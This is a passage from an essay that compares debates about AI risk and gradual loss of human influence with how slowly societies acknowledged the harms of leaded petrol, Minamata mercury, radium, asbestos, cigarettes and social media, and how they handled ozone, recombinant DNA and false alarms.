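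His argument also casts doubt on the expectation that societies will adapt calmly. Opposition could force a society to confront the problem, but it could equally split people into camps that no longer trust each other's evidence, as Grace feared.

One can also doubt that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. Democracies support pensioners and people too ill to work. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that even these governments need many working citizens, soldiers and officials. That is true, but their central prediction then concerns a kind of society that has never existed, so past oil states can make it more plausible but cannot confirm it.

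AI might also help people keep their influence. It could explain an obscure law or write a strong appeal for someone wrongly refused benefits. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI representatives for ordinary people. But companies and governments with far more money would have capable AI too. How well the representatives worked would depend on who could afford the better system and whether a human official could still change the decision.

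One way to test these views is to observe how hard it is for institutions to take work back from AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, hospitals and government offices should remain able to abandon a bad system with manageable difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues' view implies that this should become harder as trained staff disappear, even where everyone agrees that the system is bad. The difficulty of these reversals would be better evidence than their number, since institutions would also abandon fewer systems if the systems were getting better.

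## How long did past societies take to admit the harm of celebrated technologies?

Societies do correct their mistakes with new technologies, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but sometimes only after half a century. The acknowledgement lag is the time between the first credible warning about a technology and official acceptance that the danger is real. It ranged from about a year to more than fifty years for leaded petrol, the mercury pollution at Minamata, radium and asbestos.

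Much of the evidence comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes in which outside specialists reconstructed how companies and governments had handled early signs of harm. Most of the cases are false negatives, meaning hazards that were treated as safe and later proved harmful, so they are better evidence of how delays happen than of how often.

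### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors sold fewer cars than Ford and hoped a more powerful engine would help it catch up. The engine knocked because the petrol ignited too early, and the company's chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. Drivers got the benefit at once. As Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil founded the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and sales literature.

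Two years earlier, in 1922, Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor who knew of wartime research on the compound as a possible weapon, had warned the US Public Health Service that the compound would be a "serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang low over busy roads. The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered this. Midgley replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

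General Motors then paid the government's Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals. Ethyl had the right to approve drafts, and the bureau agreed to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in its internal letters. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to join the study because of who was paying for it, and soon lost his contracts with the bureau and with Standard Oil. In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within days, and 35 others had severe symptoms. The day after the fifth death, the bureau published a report that found no risk to the public.

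New York banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington, which lasted less than seven hours. The industry's speakers argued that leaded petrol was essential to American progress, that all innovation carries risks, that the dead workers had been careless, and that conditions in the street were nothing like those in the factory. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. The health scientists had wanted the company to prove that its product was safe, but after Howard's speech the burden of proof seemed to fall on them, and they seemed to be standing in the way of progress.

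Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government recognised the danger. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, publicly disagreed, arguing that 27 months of sales would have revealed any poisonings. A week earlier, he had written privately that he could agree with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, except that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *'Gift of God'*, conclude that officials and scientists came under pressure to play down the hazard for the sake of the growing oil and car industries.

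Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers over seven months. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General*). It also wrote that wider use and longer exposure might prove harmful, and that the research must not lapse. The research did lapse, and for the next forty years the companies that sold leaded petrol conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive.

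The dominant researcher was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory was funded by the industry. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that its presence was natural and harmless. When critics objected that everyone in the plant had breathed the fumes, he tested a remote farming village outside Mexico City, found lead there too, and was persuaded that he had been right. But finding lead in everybody shows only that exposure is common, not that it is natural or safe.

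Clair Patterson was a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth. Lead kept contaminating his samples, so he looked for places it had not reached, such as old layers of Greenland ice. In 1965 he reported that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publishing it because he expected it to discredit Patterson. Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl and then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

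The following year the Surgeon General told a Senate hearing that lead might be injuring children and pregnant women. In 1970 General Motors announced that its new cars would have catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so leaded petrol lost its most powerful supporter. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction in lead on health grounds in 1973 and won in the appeal courts in 1976. The last leaded petrol for cars disappeared in 1995. Nobody knows how much longer this would have taken if converters had tolerated lead.

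By 1973 American cars were emitting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. The average American child's blood contained 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000, a fall of 85 percent, though manufacturers also stopped using lead in food cans and house paint during those years. Needleman had done some of the leading research on lead and children's intelligence, and the industry had attacked him for it, so he was not a neutral historian, but the blood measurements don't depend on his account.

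His research linked higher lead levels to an average loss of about five IQ points, which the industry dismissed as small. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 percent of children score below 70. If the average falls to 95, that share rises to about 4.8 percent, or 25,000 more children in every million, though no parent or doctor could tell whether petrol was the reason for any one child's low score.

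### Minamata

The people of Minamata, a coastal town in southern Japan, had placed their hopes in a factory. Chisso, the country's largest chemical manufacturer, used a mercury catalyst there to make acetaldehyde. From 1952 it turned the acetaldehyde into octanol, a plastics ingredient that Japan had previously imported. By 1959 the factory made 85 percent of the country's octanol. It also paid half of the town's taxes, and the man who had developed its acetaldehyde process served four terms as mayor.

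Fishermen complained of damage in 1952, and a fisheries official who inspected Chisso's factory recommended testing its waste water, but the prefecture did not follow up. Around 1953, cats that ate the local fish began to stagger and convulse. On 1 May 1956, a doctor at Chisso's hospital reported an unknown illness in two young sisters. The European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, by Takashi Yorifuji, Toshihide Tsuda and Masazumi Harada, reports that by November researchers at Kumamoto University had traced the illness to fish contaminated with a heavy metal and suspected the factory. Doctors identified 54 patients that year, 17 of whom had already died, according to the National Institute for Minamata Disease's *Mercury Q&A*.

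Chisso knew more than the university did. A Chisso researcher had shown in 1951 that making acetaldehyde produced organic mercury. In October 1959 Hajime Hosokawa, the director of the company's hospital, saw the disease develop in a cat that had been eating food mixed with the factory's waste water for 78 days. The company kept the result secret and forbade further experiments until the next year. The university researchers had for a time dropped mercury from their list of suspected causes because they assumed it was too expensive for anyone to dump in the sea.

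Chisso argued publicly that other factories used the same process without making anyone ill, and that nobody had explained how the mercury in its catalyst could become organic mercury. Trade ministry officials repeated this to their colleagues and warned that economic growth depended on the company. Their advice on the factory was "Never stop it!" A committee of eminent Tokyo professors, paid for mainly by Chisso, helped promote a rival theory that blamed substances called amines. In December 1959 the company installed a purifier that could not remove methylmercury, the poison responsible, and most residents believed the danger would soon be over. Chisso also gave patients small sums of "sympathy money" in return for a promise to claim nothing more, even if its waste turned out to be the cause.

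The government could have acted without knowing the chemistry. A food safety law already allowed officials to ban the sale of poisonous fish, and another prefecture, Shizuoka, had used it against shellfish in 1950 without knowing which poison was in them. In 1957 the health ministry refused to apply the law at Minamata, saying there was no clear evidence that *all* the fish in the area were poisonous. When a lawyer later asked the official responsible why he had been willing to go beyond the law to import polio vaccine but not to use the law here, he replied that there had been no Chisso behind the polio outbreak.

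In 1965 the same disease appeared in Niigata, near a factory owned by the second-largest producer of acetaldehyde. This refuted the argument that no other factory had caused the disease. More than 1,500 people suffered there. The government accepted the cause of both outbreaks on 26 September 1968, about four months after Chisso had stopped using the process, which it no longer needed. By then, Chisso's factory had put 488 tonnes of mercury into the sea.

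Japan had officially recognised 2,273 patients by September 2011. The National Institute for Minamata Disease counts 3,000 by the end of 2024, including those in Niigata, and another 38,320 people who receive medical aid without full recognition. The true number is unknown, partly because the authorities never properly surveyed the people who had eaten the fish. The environment minister and Chisso's president apologised again at a ceremony in May 2026 (Jiji Press, *Ceremony Held on 70th Anniv. Of Minamata Disease Recognition*, 2026). The government was still preparing a survey (Jiji Press, *Japan to Begin Minamata Disease Survey as Early as This Year*).

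### Radium

Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in 1898, and its glow and supposed healing powers soon made it fashionable. By the 1910s and 1920s, manufacturers were putting it in cosmetics and health tonics, according to ORAU's *Radium Girls*. Radithor, one of the best-known tonics, was radium in distilled water, and its maker advertised it for more than 150 disorders. *Radithor and the era of mild radium therapy* puts worldwide sales at over 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930. Each bottle cost a dollar, at a profit margin of about 400 percent, according to ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)*. Radium was more useful in luminous paint, which let people read watches and ships' compasses in the dark.

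The women who painted watch dials for the U.S. Radium Corporation in New Jersey licked their brushes to keep a sharp point, and swallowed a little radium each time. Supervisors told them that the paint was safe and might even improve their looks. In 1924, as the women's jaws began to decay, the company asked Cecil Drinker of Harvard to investigate. According to the Science Museum Group's *The Radium Girls*, he found radioactive dust everywhere and told the company in June that radium was the likely cause.

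The company's president, Arthur Roeder, insisted that the women had caught an infection elsewhere, and threatened to sue if Drinker published his report. The company also spread a rumour that the women had syphilis. It then sent the state labour department a doctored version of the report, according to which "every girl is in perfect condition". *Deadly occupation, forged report* (Harvard School of Public Health, 2013) describes how Alice Hamilton, a colleague of Drinker's who also spoke at the leaded petrol conference, found out in 1925 and told him. Drinker then published his report, the state's labour commissioner ordered the company to carry out all his safety recommendations, and the factory closed.

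Radium tonics lasted longer. Regulators began to introduce controls after Eben Byers, a rich Pittsburgh sportsman who regularly drank the tonic Radithor, died of radium poisoning in 1932. Time's *Medicine Radium Drinks* reported that the doctor who had prescribed it still attributed the death to something else, and said he had drunk as much Radithor himself and felt healthy. Radium paint stayed in use, under better working conditions, until it was banned in the 1960s.

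Nobody has a complete count of the dead. The harm was very uneven. Among the dial workers who started before 1930 and were later traced by researchers, about 42 percent were still alive in the mid-1980s. This unevenness helped the victims' case, because a few dozen young women from the same workroom had the same rare and horrible injury. That was much harder to blame on bad luck than a slight loss of intelligence across a whole country.

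### Asbestos

Asbestos deserved some of its reputation as the "magic mineral". Its fibres can be spun and woven like cotton, and they don't burn. Builders and shipyards used it to keep fires from spreading, and it must have saved many lives.

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, and a microscope showed its particles were sharp and jagged. At about the same time a London doctor, Montague Murray, treated a dying man who said he was the last survivor of ten people from one workroom. Murray told a government committee about him in 1906. One patient's recollection is weak evidence, but insurers reached similar conclusions, and by 1918 American and Canadian companies generally refused to sell life insurance to asbestos workers.

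In 1935 the president of one large American asbestos manufacturer wrote to another firm's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Needleman and Gee mention that when early studies of asbestos workers found cancer, manufacturers got the word replaced with "tumour" or "malignancy".

British officials accepted part of the danger of asbestos fairly early. A government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers, and dust regulations followed in 1931. The regulations covered certain factory jobs but not the far larger number of people who cut, fitted and removed asbestos in ships and buildings. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that men who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare cancer, including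 in some patients whose only known exposure was living near the mines.

Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999, and the European Union completed its ban in 2005. The US EPA tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but a court threw out most of the rule two years later. It took the agency until 2024 to ban the last type still being imported.

Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so people are still dying from exposure long ago. The World Health Organization estimates that workplace exposure to asbestos kills more than 200,000 people a year. On one day in November 2026, Japan's environment minister ruled on 216 claims for relief and accepted asbestos as the cause in 105, according to 日本時事新聞's *石綿救済法で環境相が216件を判定 105件が石綿起因、73件は追加資料待ち* (2026). Another 73 claimants had to send in more medical evidence.

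### Measuring the lag

| Technology | First credible warning | Official acceptance | Lag | End of main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US | 1922 | 1973 | 51 years | 1995 |
| Mercury at Minamata | 1956 | 1968 | 12 years | 1968 |
| Radium dials, New Jersey | 1924 | 1925 | 1 year | 1960s |
| Radium tonics, US | 1924 | 1932 | 8 years | Early 1930s |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931 | 33 years | 1999 |
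| Cigarettes, US | 1950 | 1964 | 14 years | Still on sale |

The warning dates mark when someone with relevant expertise first named both the product and the harm, among the warnings described above. The sources are Clark's letter, the Kumamoto researchers' report, Drinker's findings and Deane's inspection. Drinker's findings also set the date for tonics, because tonics put the same element in the body. For cigarettes, the date is when the first large studies linked smoking with lung cancer.

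Official acceptance means the first government decision or finding that treated the harm as real. For leaded petrol this is the EPA's order, for Minamata the government's statement, for the dial painters the labour commissioner's ruling, for asbestos the dust regulations, and for cigarettes the Surgeon General's report. The date for tonics is rougher because controls developed after Byers's death.

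Other start and end dates are defensible. If the Surgeon General's 1966 Senate testimony counts as acceptance, the lag for leaded petrol falls to 44 years. If the fishermen's 1952 complaint counts as a credible warning, the lag at Minamata rises to 16 years. The British asbestos rules of 1931 addressed lung scarring, as the evidence on cancer came later.

Societies often took a long time to end a harm after accepting that it existed. Britain took 68 years to go from its first asbestos rules to a full ban. At Minamata, production ended first, and the government admitted the cause of the disease once there was no longer any production to protect.

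These warnings also look clearer now than they did then. Clark had no measurements of lead in city streets, so an official in 1922 could reasonably have doubted him, but could also have sent someone to measure it. The 1926 committee asked for this kind of research, and the government's worst mistake was leaving it to Ethyl. Doubting a warning for a year or two while somebody checked it would have done far less harm.

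### Manufacturing doubt

Some of the delay was deliberate. The European Environment Agency calls it "manufacturing doubt" when businesses try to make the science on their products look less settled than it is. Cigarette makers are the best-documented example because lawsuits later forced them to hand over millions of pages of internal papers.

By December 1953, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and experimenters had produced tumours in mice with cigarette tar. That month the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. They pointed out that scientists disagreed about the causes of lung cancer and promised money for research. The money funded a good deal of respectable science, much of it on other possible causes of disease. An executive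 at Brown & Williamson summed up the strategy as "Doubt is our product" in 1969.

A company doesn't have to prove its product is safe to keep selling it. If the public and the government think experts are still divided about the harm, most people will go on as before. The company can therefore call for more research indefinitely and sound more scientific than its critics.

A sponsor can also make a harmful product look safe without faking anything. Suppose a chemical doubles the risk of some disease from 1 to 2 percent, and a sponsor pays for many honest studies with 100 exposed people in each. Without the chemical, each study would find one case on average. With it, the chance that a study finds no more than one case is 0.98¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹⁹, or about 40 percent. Around four in ten studies will therefore seem to clear the product, and the sponsor can publicise those. Critics of the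 Bureau of Mines made much the same complaint in the 1920s, that it had used too few animals and watched them for too short a time.

Chisso and U.S. Radium used similar tactics. Chisso refused to discuss the cause until it was given the exact chemical mechanism, then criticised the university researchers for having considered other metals first. The researchers had indeed suspected manganese, thallium and selenium before mercury, but scientists are supposed to doubt things. An honest sceptic and a hired one can raise the same objections, and outsiders usually can't see the evidence that would expose the hired one at the time, such as the result of Hosokawa's cat experiment.

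Needleman and Gee describe a dinner at which Needleman asked a DuPont representative why a company with so many good chemists had not developed a safer additive. After a fair amount of wine, the man told him that DuPont's economists expected petrol sales to level off, so a new additive was not worth the $100 million it would cost. Needleman concluded that the scientific debate had been "merely a shadow play". This is one man's memory of a conversation, but it would explain why new evidence never seemed to change the company's position.

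### Social media and adolescents

Social media may or may not belong on this list. It gave young people an easy way to keep up with friends, and for years the companies behind it described connecting the world as their mission. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen had taken when she left the company. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues, and that for most other problems, more of the girls affected said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Such surveys record how users think a service affects them, and users may overestimate or underestimate the harm.

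Court filings against Meta, Facebook's owner, revealed stronger internal evidence in November 2025. In a 2020 project, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and said its method was flawed, because participants who expected to feel better might say that they did. That criticism is fair, but it would be more convincing if Meta had published the result and let others raise it.

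Published studies have found small effects in the same direction. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, some of them Meta researchers, studied about 35,000 adult users and paid some of them to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Meta funded the project and helped to run it. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04 standard deviations. Another team compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times in its first years and found that its arrival made students' mental health slightly worse.

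This evidence does not settle the matter for a thirteen-year-old girl, because the participants were adults or college students and an average can hide serious harm to a minority. Someone who quits alone may also feel left out, which might not happen if a whole class quit together. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The same year the Surgeon General warned that nobody had shown it to be safe enough for them either. The two statements are compatible, and choosing between them depends on whether critics must prove harm or companies must prove safety, the same question that arose in 1925.

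Courts and governments have acted on social media while it is still unclear whether it harms teenagers in general. Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms in December 2025. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of young users. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, and awarded her $6 million. The companies rejected the findings. Each jury ruled only on a particular plaintiff or set of statements, so the verdicts are weaker evidence about teenagers in general than the headlines implied. The table of lags omits social media because it is still unclear what governments would be acknowledging.

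### What recurs

In the clearest cases, people got the benefits straight away and could see where they came from, as when drivers heard their engines stop knocking. The harm came years later and was spread over many people, or fell on a few whom nobody important listened to, and sellers had the best evidence of it in their files. Societies admitted the harm soonest where one of these conditions was missing, as with the dial painters.

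The European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from the fourteen cases in its first volume, published in 2001. Leaded petrol and Minamata were not among them, so the two make a modest test of whether the lessons apply more widely. Each has a counterpart in one case or the other:

| Lesson | What happened |
|---|---|
| Allow for ignorance as well as known risks | Doctors believed that the placenta kept out poisons, and took babies with Minamata disease for cases of cerebral palsy |
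| Pay for long-term monitoring | Kumamoto's officials stopped testing fishermen's hair for mercury in 1962, and never told them the results |
| Look for blind spots | Researchers at Minamata concentrated on severe cases and missed milder poisoning |
| Overcome barriers between disciplines | Toxicologists attacked Patterson for straying from rocks to people |
| Consider real-world conditions | Hamilton asked in 1925 how anyone could control lead across a whole country |
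| Scrutinise the claimed benefits | A 1973 advertisement said that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day; the EPA's estimate was 30,000 |
| Compare alternatives | Midgley promoted alcohol as a knock-free fuel in 1921, but by 1925 was telling the public that only lead would do |
| Use lay and local knowledge | A mother told Harada that her unborn son had absorbed the mercury she ate; he thought it fanciful, and she was right |
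| Take account of different groups' values | A union delegate at the 1925 conference opposed any progress that seriously injured people |
| Keep regulators independent | In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop calling leaded petrol dangerous |
| Remove institutional obstacles | Kumamoto's government could have banned the fish itself, but asked Tokyo |
| Avoid "paralysis by analysis" | Britain set an action level for lead in blood once nearly everyone was already below it |

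The lessons are so broad that a determined reader could probably fit them to any disaster. They also give little guidance on when to stop worrying, which matters just as much to anyone deciding whether to act on a warning that may be false.

### Where AI differs

The makers of AI warn the public about it themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules, and Anthropic's Hubinger has put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10 percent. Nobody at Ethyl gave comparable warnings about leaded gasoline. So the public doesn't need an outsider like Alice Hamilton to reveal that AI may be dangerous. However, general warnings are a poor substitute for data on how serious the danger is, and the companies still hold most of that evidence. METR, for example, had to leave out much of what it found most informative at Anthropic.

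Admitting a danger also doesn't commit anyone to stopping. Hayhurst agreed in private that lead was harmful, but thought America had to accept such hazards "if we are to survive among the nations". AI developers who fear less careful rivals publicly make a similar argument. Their argument may be stronger than his, since other countries in his time were already using alcohol blends to prevent engine knock.

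Manufacturers who ask for regulation do not necessarily get it. Needleman and Gee describe how Josiah Wedgwood, a nineteenth-century British pottery manufacturer, was troubled by lead poisoning in his factories and by competitors who took less care. He asked the government to extend its factory laws to the potteries so that everyone would have to meet the same standard. Other manufacturers objected, and the rules took about thirty years to arrive.

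Past harms also left physical evidence that doctors could find once they examined the victims, such as mercury in hair or scars on an X-ray. The gravest harms that people fear from superintelligence have not happened, so the case for acting rests on forecasts, as Clark's did in 1922. An air sample could test his forecast, but it is much less clear what measurement could show whether a future AI system will stay under human control.

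These societies also survived admitting the harm late. Children's blood lead fell within a few years once there was less lead in petrol, although nobody could undo the harm to earlier children. In the invented example, a society has four years to respond but needs six. A lag like Minamata's would last three times as long as that four-year window, before anybody had begun to act. Of the six lags in the table, only the dial painters' would fit within it, and their case involved a forged report, a stubborn colleague of its author and unmistakable injuries.

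## When did societies act early, and when did they raise false alarms?

Governments and scientists acted much faster on the ozone layer and recombinant DNA than societies did on leaded petrol, Minamata and asbestos. Grace thinks people took those first two dangers seriously without a fire alarm. Governments have also sometimes acted quickly against dangers that did not exist.

### The ozone layer

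Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s. They did not burn and were not poisonous, which made them much safer than earlier refrigerants, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs were so stable that they would drift up into the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light would break them apart there and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from that light:

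Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFC sprays before anyone had observed any ozone loss. They warned that losing 10 percent of the ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Consumers boycotted sprays, and Canada, the United States and a few Nordic countries banned most of them. earth.fm's *Back from the brink* dates the American ban to 1978, which makes the acknowledgement lag four years, compared with 51 for leaded petrol. But most countries did nothing, and growing use of CFCs in other products cancelled out the gain.

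In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer, but as Jehn (2026) points out, it didn't commit them to cut their use of CFCs. The same year, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. At first it required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. According to The Conversation's *Saving the ozone layer*, the science was still unsettled, so the negotiators wrote a treaty that governments could tighten or loosen as the science became clearer. Governments soon tightened it to require a complete phase-out.

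The small number of producers helped. The American company DuPont alone had a quarter of the market. Accounts differ on whether it had substitutes before the treaty. Jehn thinks DuPont backed a phase-out only once it had found them. According to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), the company insisted for years that alternatives were technically impossible, then announced some shortly after the signing. Both accounts may be partly right. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Selling it in bulk was harder, and according to MIT Technology Review, the company spent $500 million developing substitutes after the treaty created a market for them.

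DuPont also expected to profit. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that an international ban offered the big producers a better market. Other countries with large CFC industries, including Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union, had opposed regulation. The Montreal Protocol put pressure on them by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay for alternatives.

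Widespread public alarm seems to have mattered less. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* cites an American poll from the winter after the signing, in which ozone ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems and fewer than half of respondents were seriously concerned about it. If a few governments and companies can solve a problem, it may be enough for them to agree that it exists.

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization expects the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066, 92 years after the first warning. Progress is hard to see from one year to the next. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, but NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, ranks the 2026 hole seventh-largest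 in 48 years and attributes its size to unusual weather.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg at Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that might give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance or genes from animal viruses. Researchers appear to have complied.

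About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The precautions ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded. As tests and experience revealed no special hazard, the NIH began relaxing the rules at the end of the decade. By 1982 Americans with diabetes could use human insulin made by modified bacteria.

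The original fears now look exaggerated, but the pause lasted only about seven months. It was also unusually easy to arrange, because the people who asked for it were the ones who had to stop work, and many depended on a public funder that could enforce the rules. They kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

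Critics of regulation often argue that precaution leads governments to act against dangers that are minor or imaginary. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature for examples and found 88. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the risk was not real. Only four cases passed:

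| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| No government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had ignored other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the "real risks" was the destruction of the ozone layer, which some critics in the 1990s had still dismissed.

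From 1977, the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats, though apparently through a mechanism that does not matter in people. American regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria, despite growing evidence that irradiated food was safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had extra corn planted because it expected southern corn leaf blight to ruin the harvest again, but the disease did much less damage that year.

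The response to swine flu did the most harm. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918–19, and several theories suggested that a big epidemic was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution". The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people got the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

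Ford's gamble was defensible on cost. The 1968 flu epidemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the $135 million programme was worth the money as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 7 percent (135 ÷ 1,950). But officials wrongly treated making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. A member of the advisory committee had suggested stockpiling doses until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. By some accounts, the programme's leaders rejected this during a coffee break because they thought distribution would take too long.

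### How far to trust the count

Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced". Most of their cases came from a handful of works, several of them attacks on overregulation, yet only four were good examples of false positives. This is awkward for the critics if these were the best examples available. But such books collect famous scares, and few people hear about a product that a company abandoned before launch, so the list may miss false positives of that kind. It also omits the NIH rules on recombinant DNA, which arguably meet the definition of a false positive.

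The largest group is the 32 undecided cases. Suppose we leave out the 24 cases that Hansen and Tickner excluded for other reasons and assume that governments acted in the remaining 64. The number of false alarms would then be 4 (6 percent) if every undecided risk turns out to be real, or 36 (56 percent) if none does. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether false alarms are rare.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that an earlier version of the study labelled many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. The later list includes at least one odd choice, the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which it classes as a real risk although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe.

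The definition also leaves out harm that people do to themselves because of a scare. After the MMR scare, for example, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, even though health authorities still recommended the vaccine. The Scientific Alliance complains in an opinion piece on Cambridge Network that, under this definition, a campaign against a harmless product cannot count unless a government acts on it.

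Hansen and Tickner suggest that societies can correct false alarms quickly, but two of their four cases don't fit this well. Saccharin carried a warning label for 23 years, until 2000, which is almost twice as long as the delay at Minamata. Regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, and the World Health Organization's reassuring review of food irradiation appeared 13 years later, in 1981.

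### Nuclear power and invisible costs

Nuclear power is probably the critics' best example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American utilities stopped ordering reactors for decades and burned a lot of coal. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl. If fear of reactors kept coal plants running, precaution led to many deaths.

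Hansen and Tickner reply that financial problems contributed more than fear to nuclear power's decline. Of 191 planned or unfinished reactors, utilities had already delayed 122 and cancelled nine by late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident. Borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. They also cite the unsolved problem of radioactive waste. The early delays and cancellations are good evidence that the accident did not start the decline, but precaution may still have contributed, because stricter safety rules also made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Those costs are difficult to separate from the rest.

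Whatever the true number of deaths, nobody can identify the victims. No doctor can trace a death from lung disease to a reactor that a utility never built, the way a doctor could trace a dial painter's ruined jaw to radium. The benefits of a technology that people gave up are just as hard to see, so any count of false alarms tends to understate the harm they caused.

### How often do warnings prove right?

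We cannot answer this question from collections of disasters like the European Environment Agency's, because their editors chose mostly cases that ended badly. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* instead lists failed predictions that war, overpopulation, pollution or exhausted resources would destroy civilisation. This selection is biased too, because nobody could have written the essay if one of those predictions had come true. The essay also mentions CFCs and acid rain as problems that industry has solved, although governments had to act on the warnings first.

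An invented example shows how misleading both kinds of collection can be. Suppose experts issue 200 serious warnings about new technologies over a century:

| | Danger was real | No real danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government acted early | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Government did not act early | 28 | 142 | 170 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

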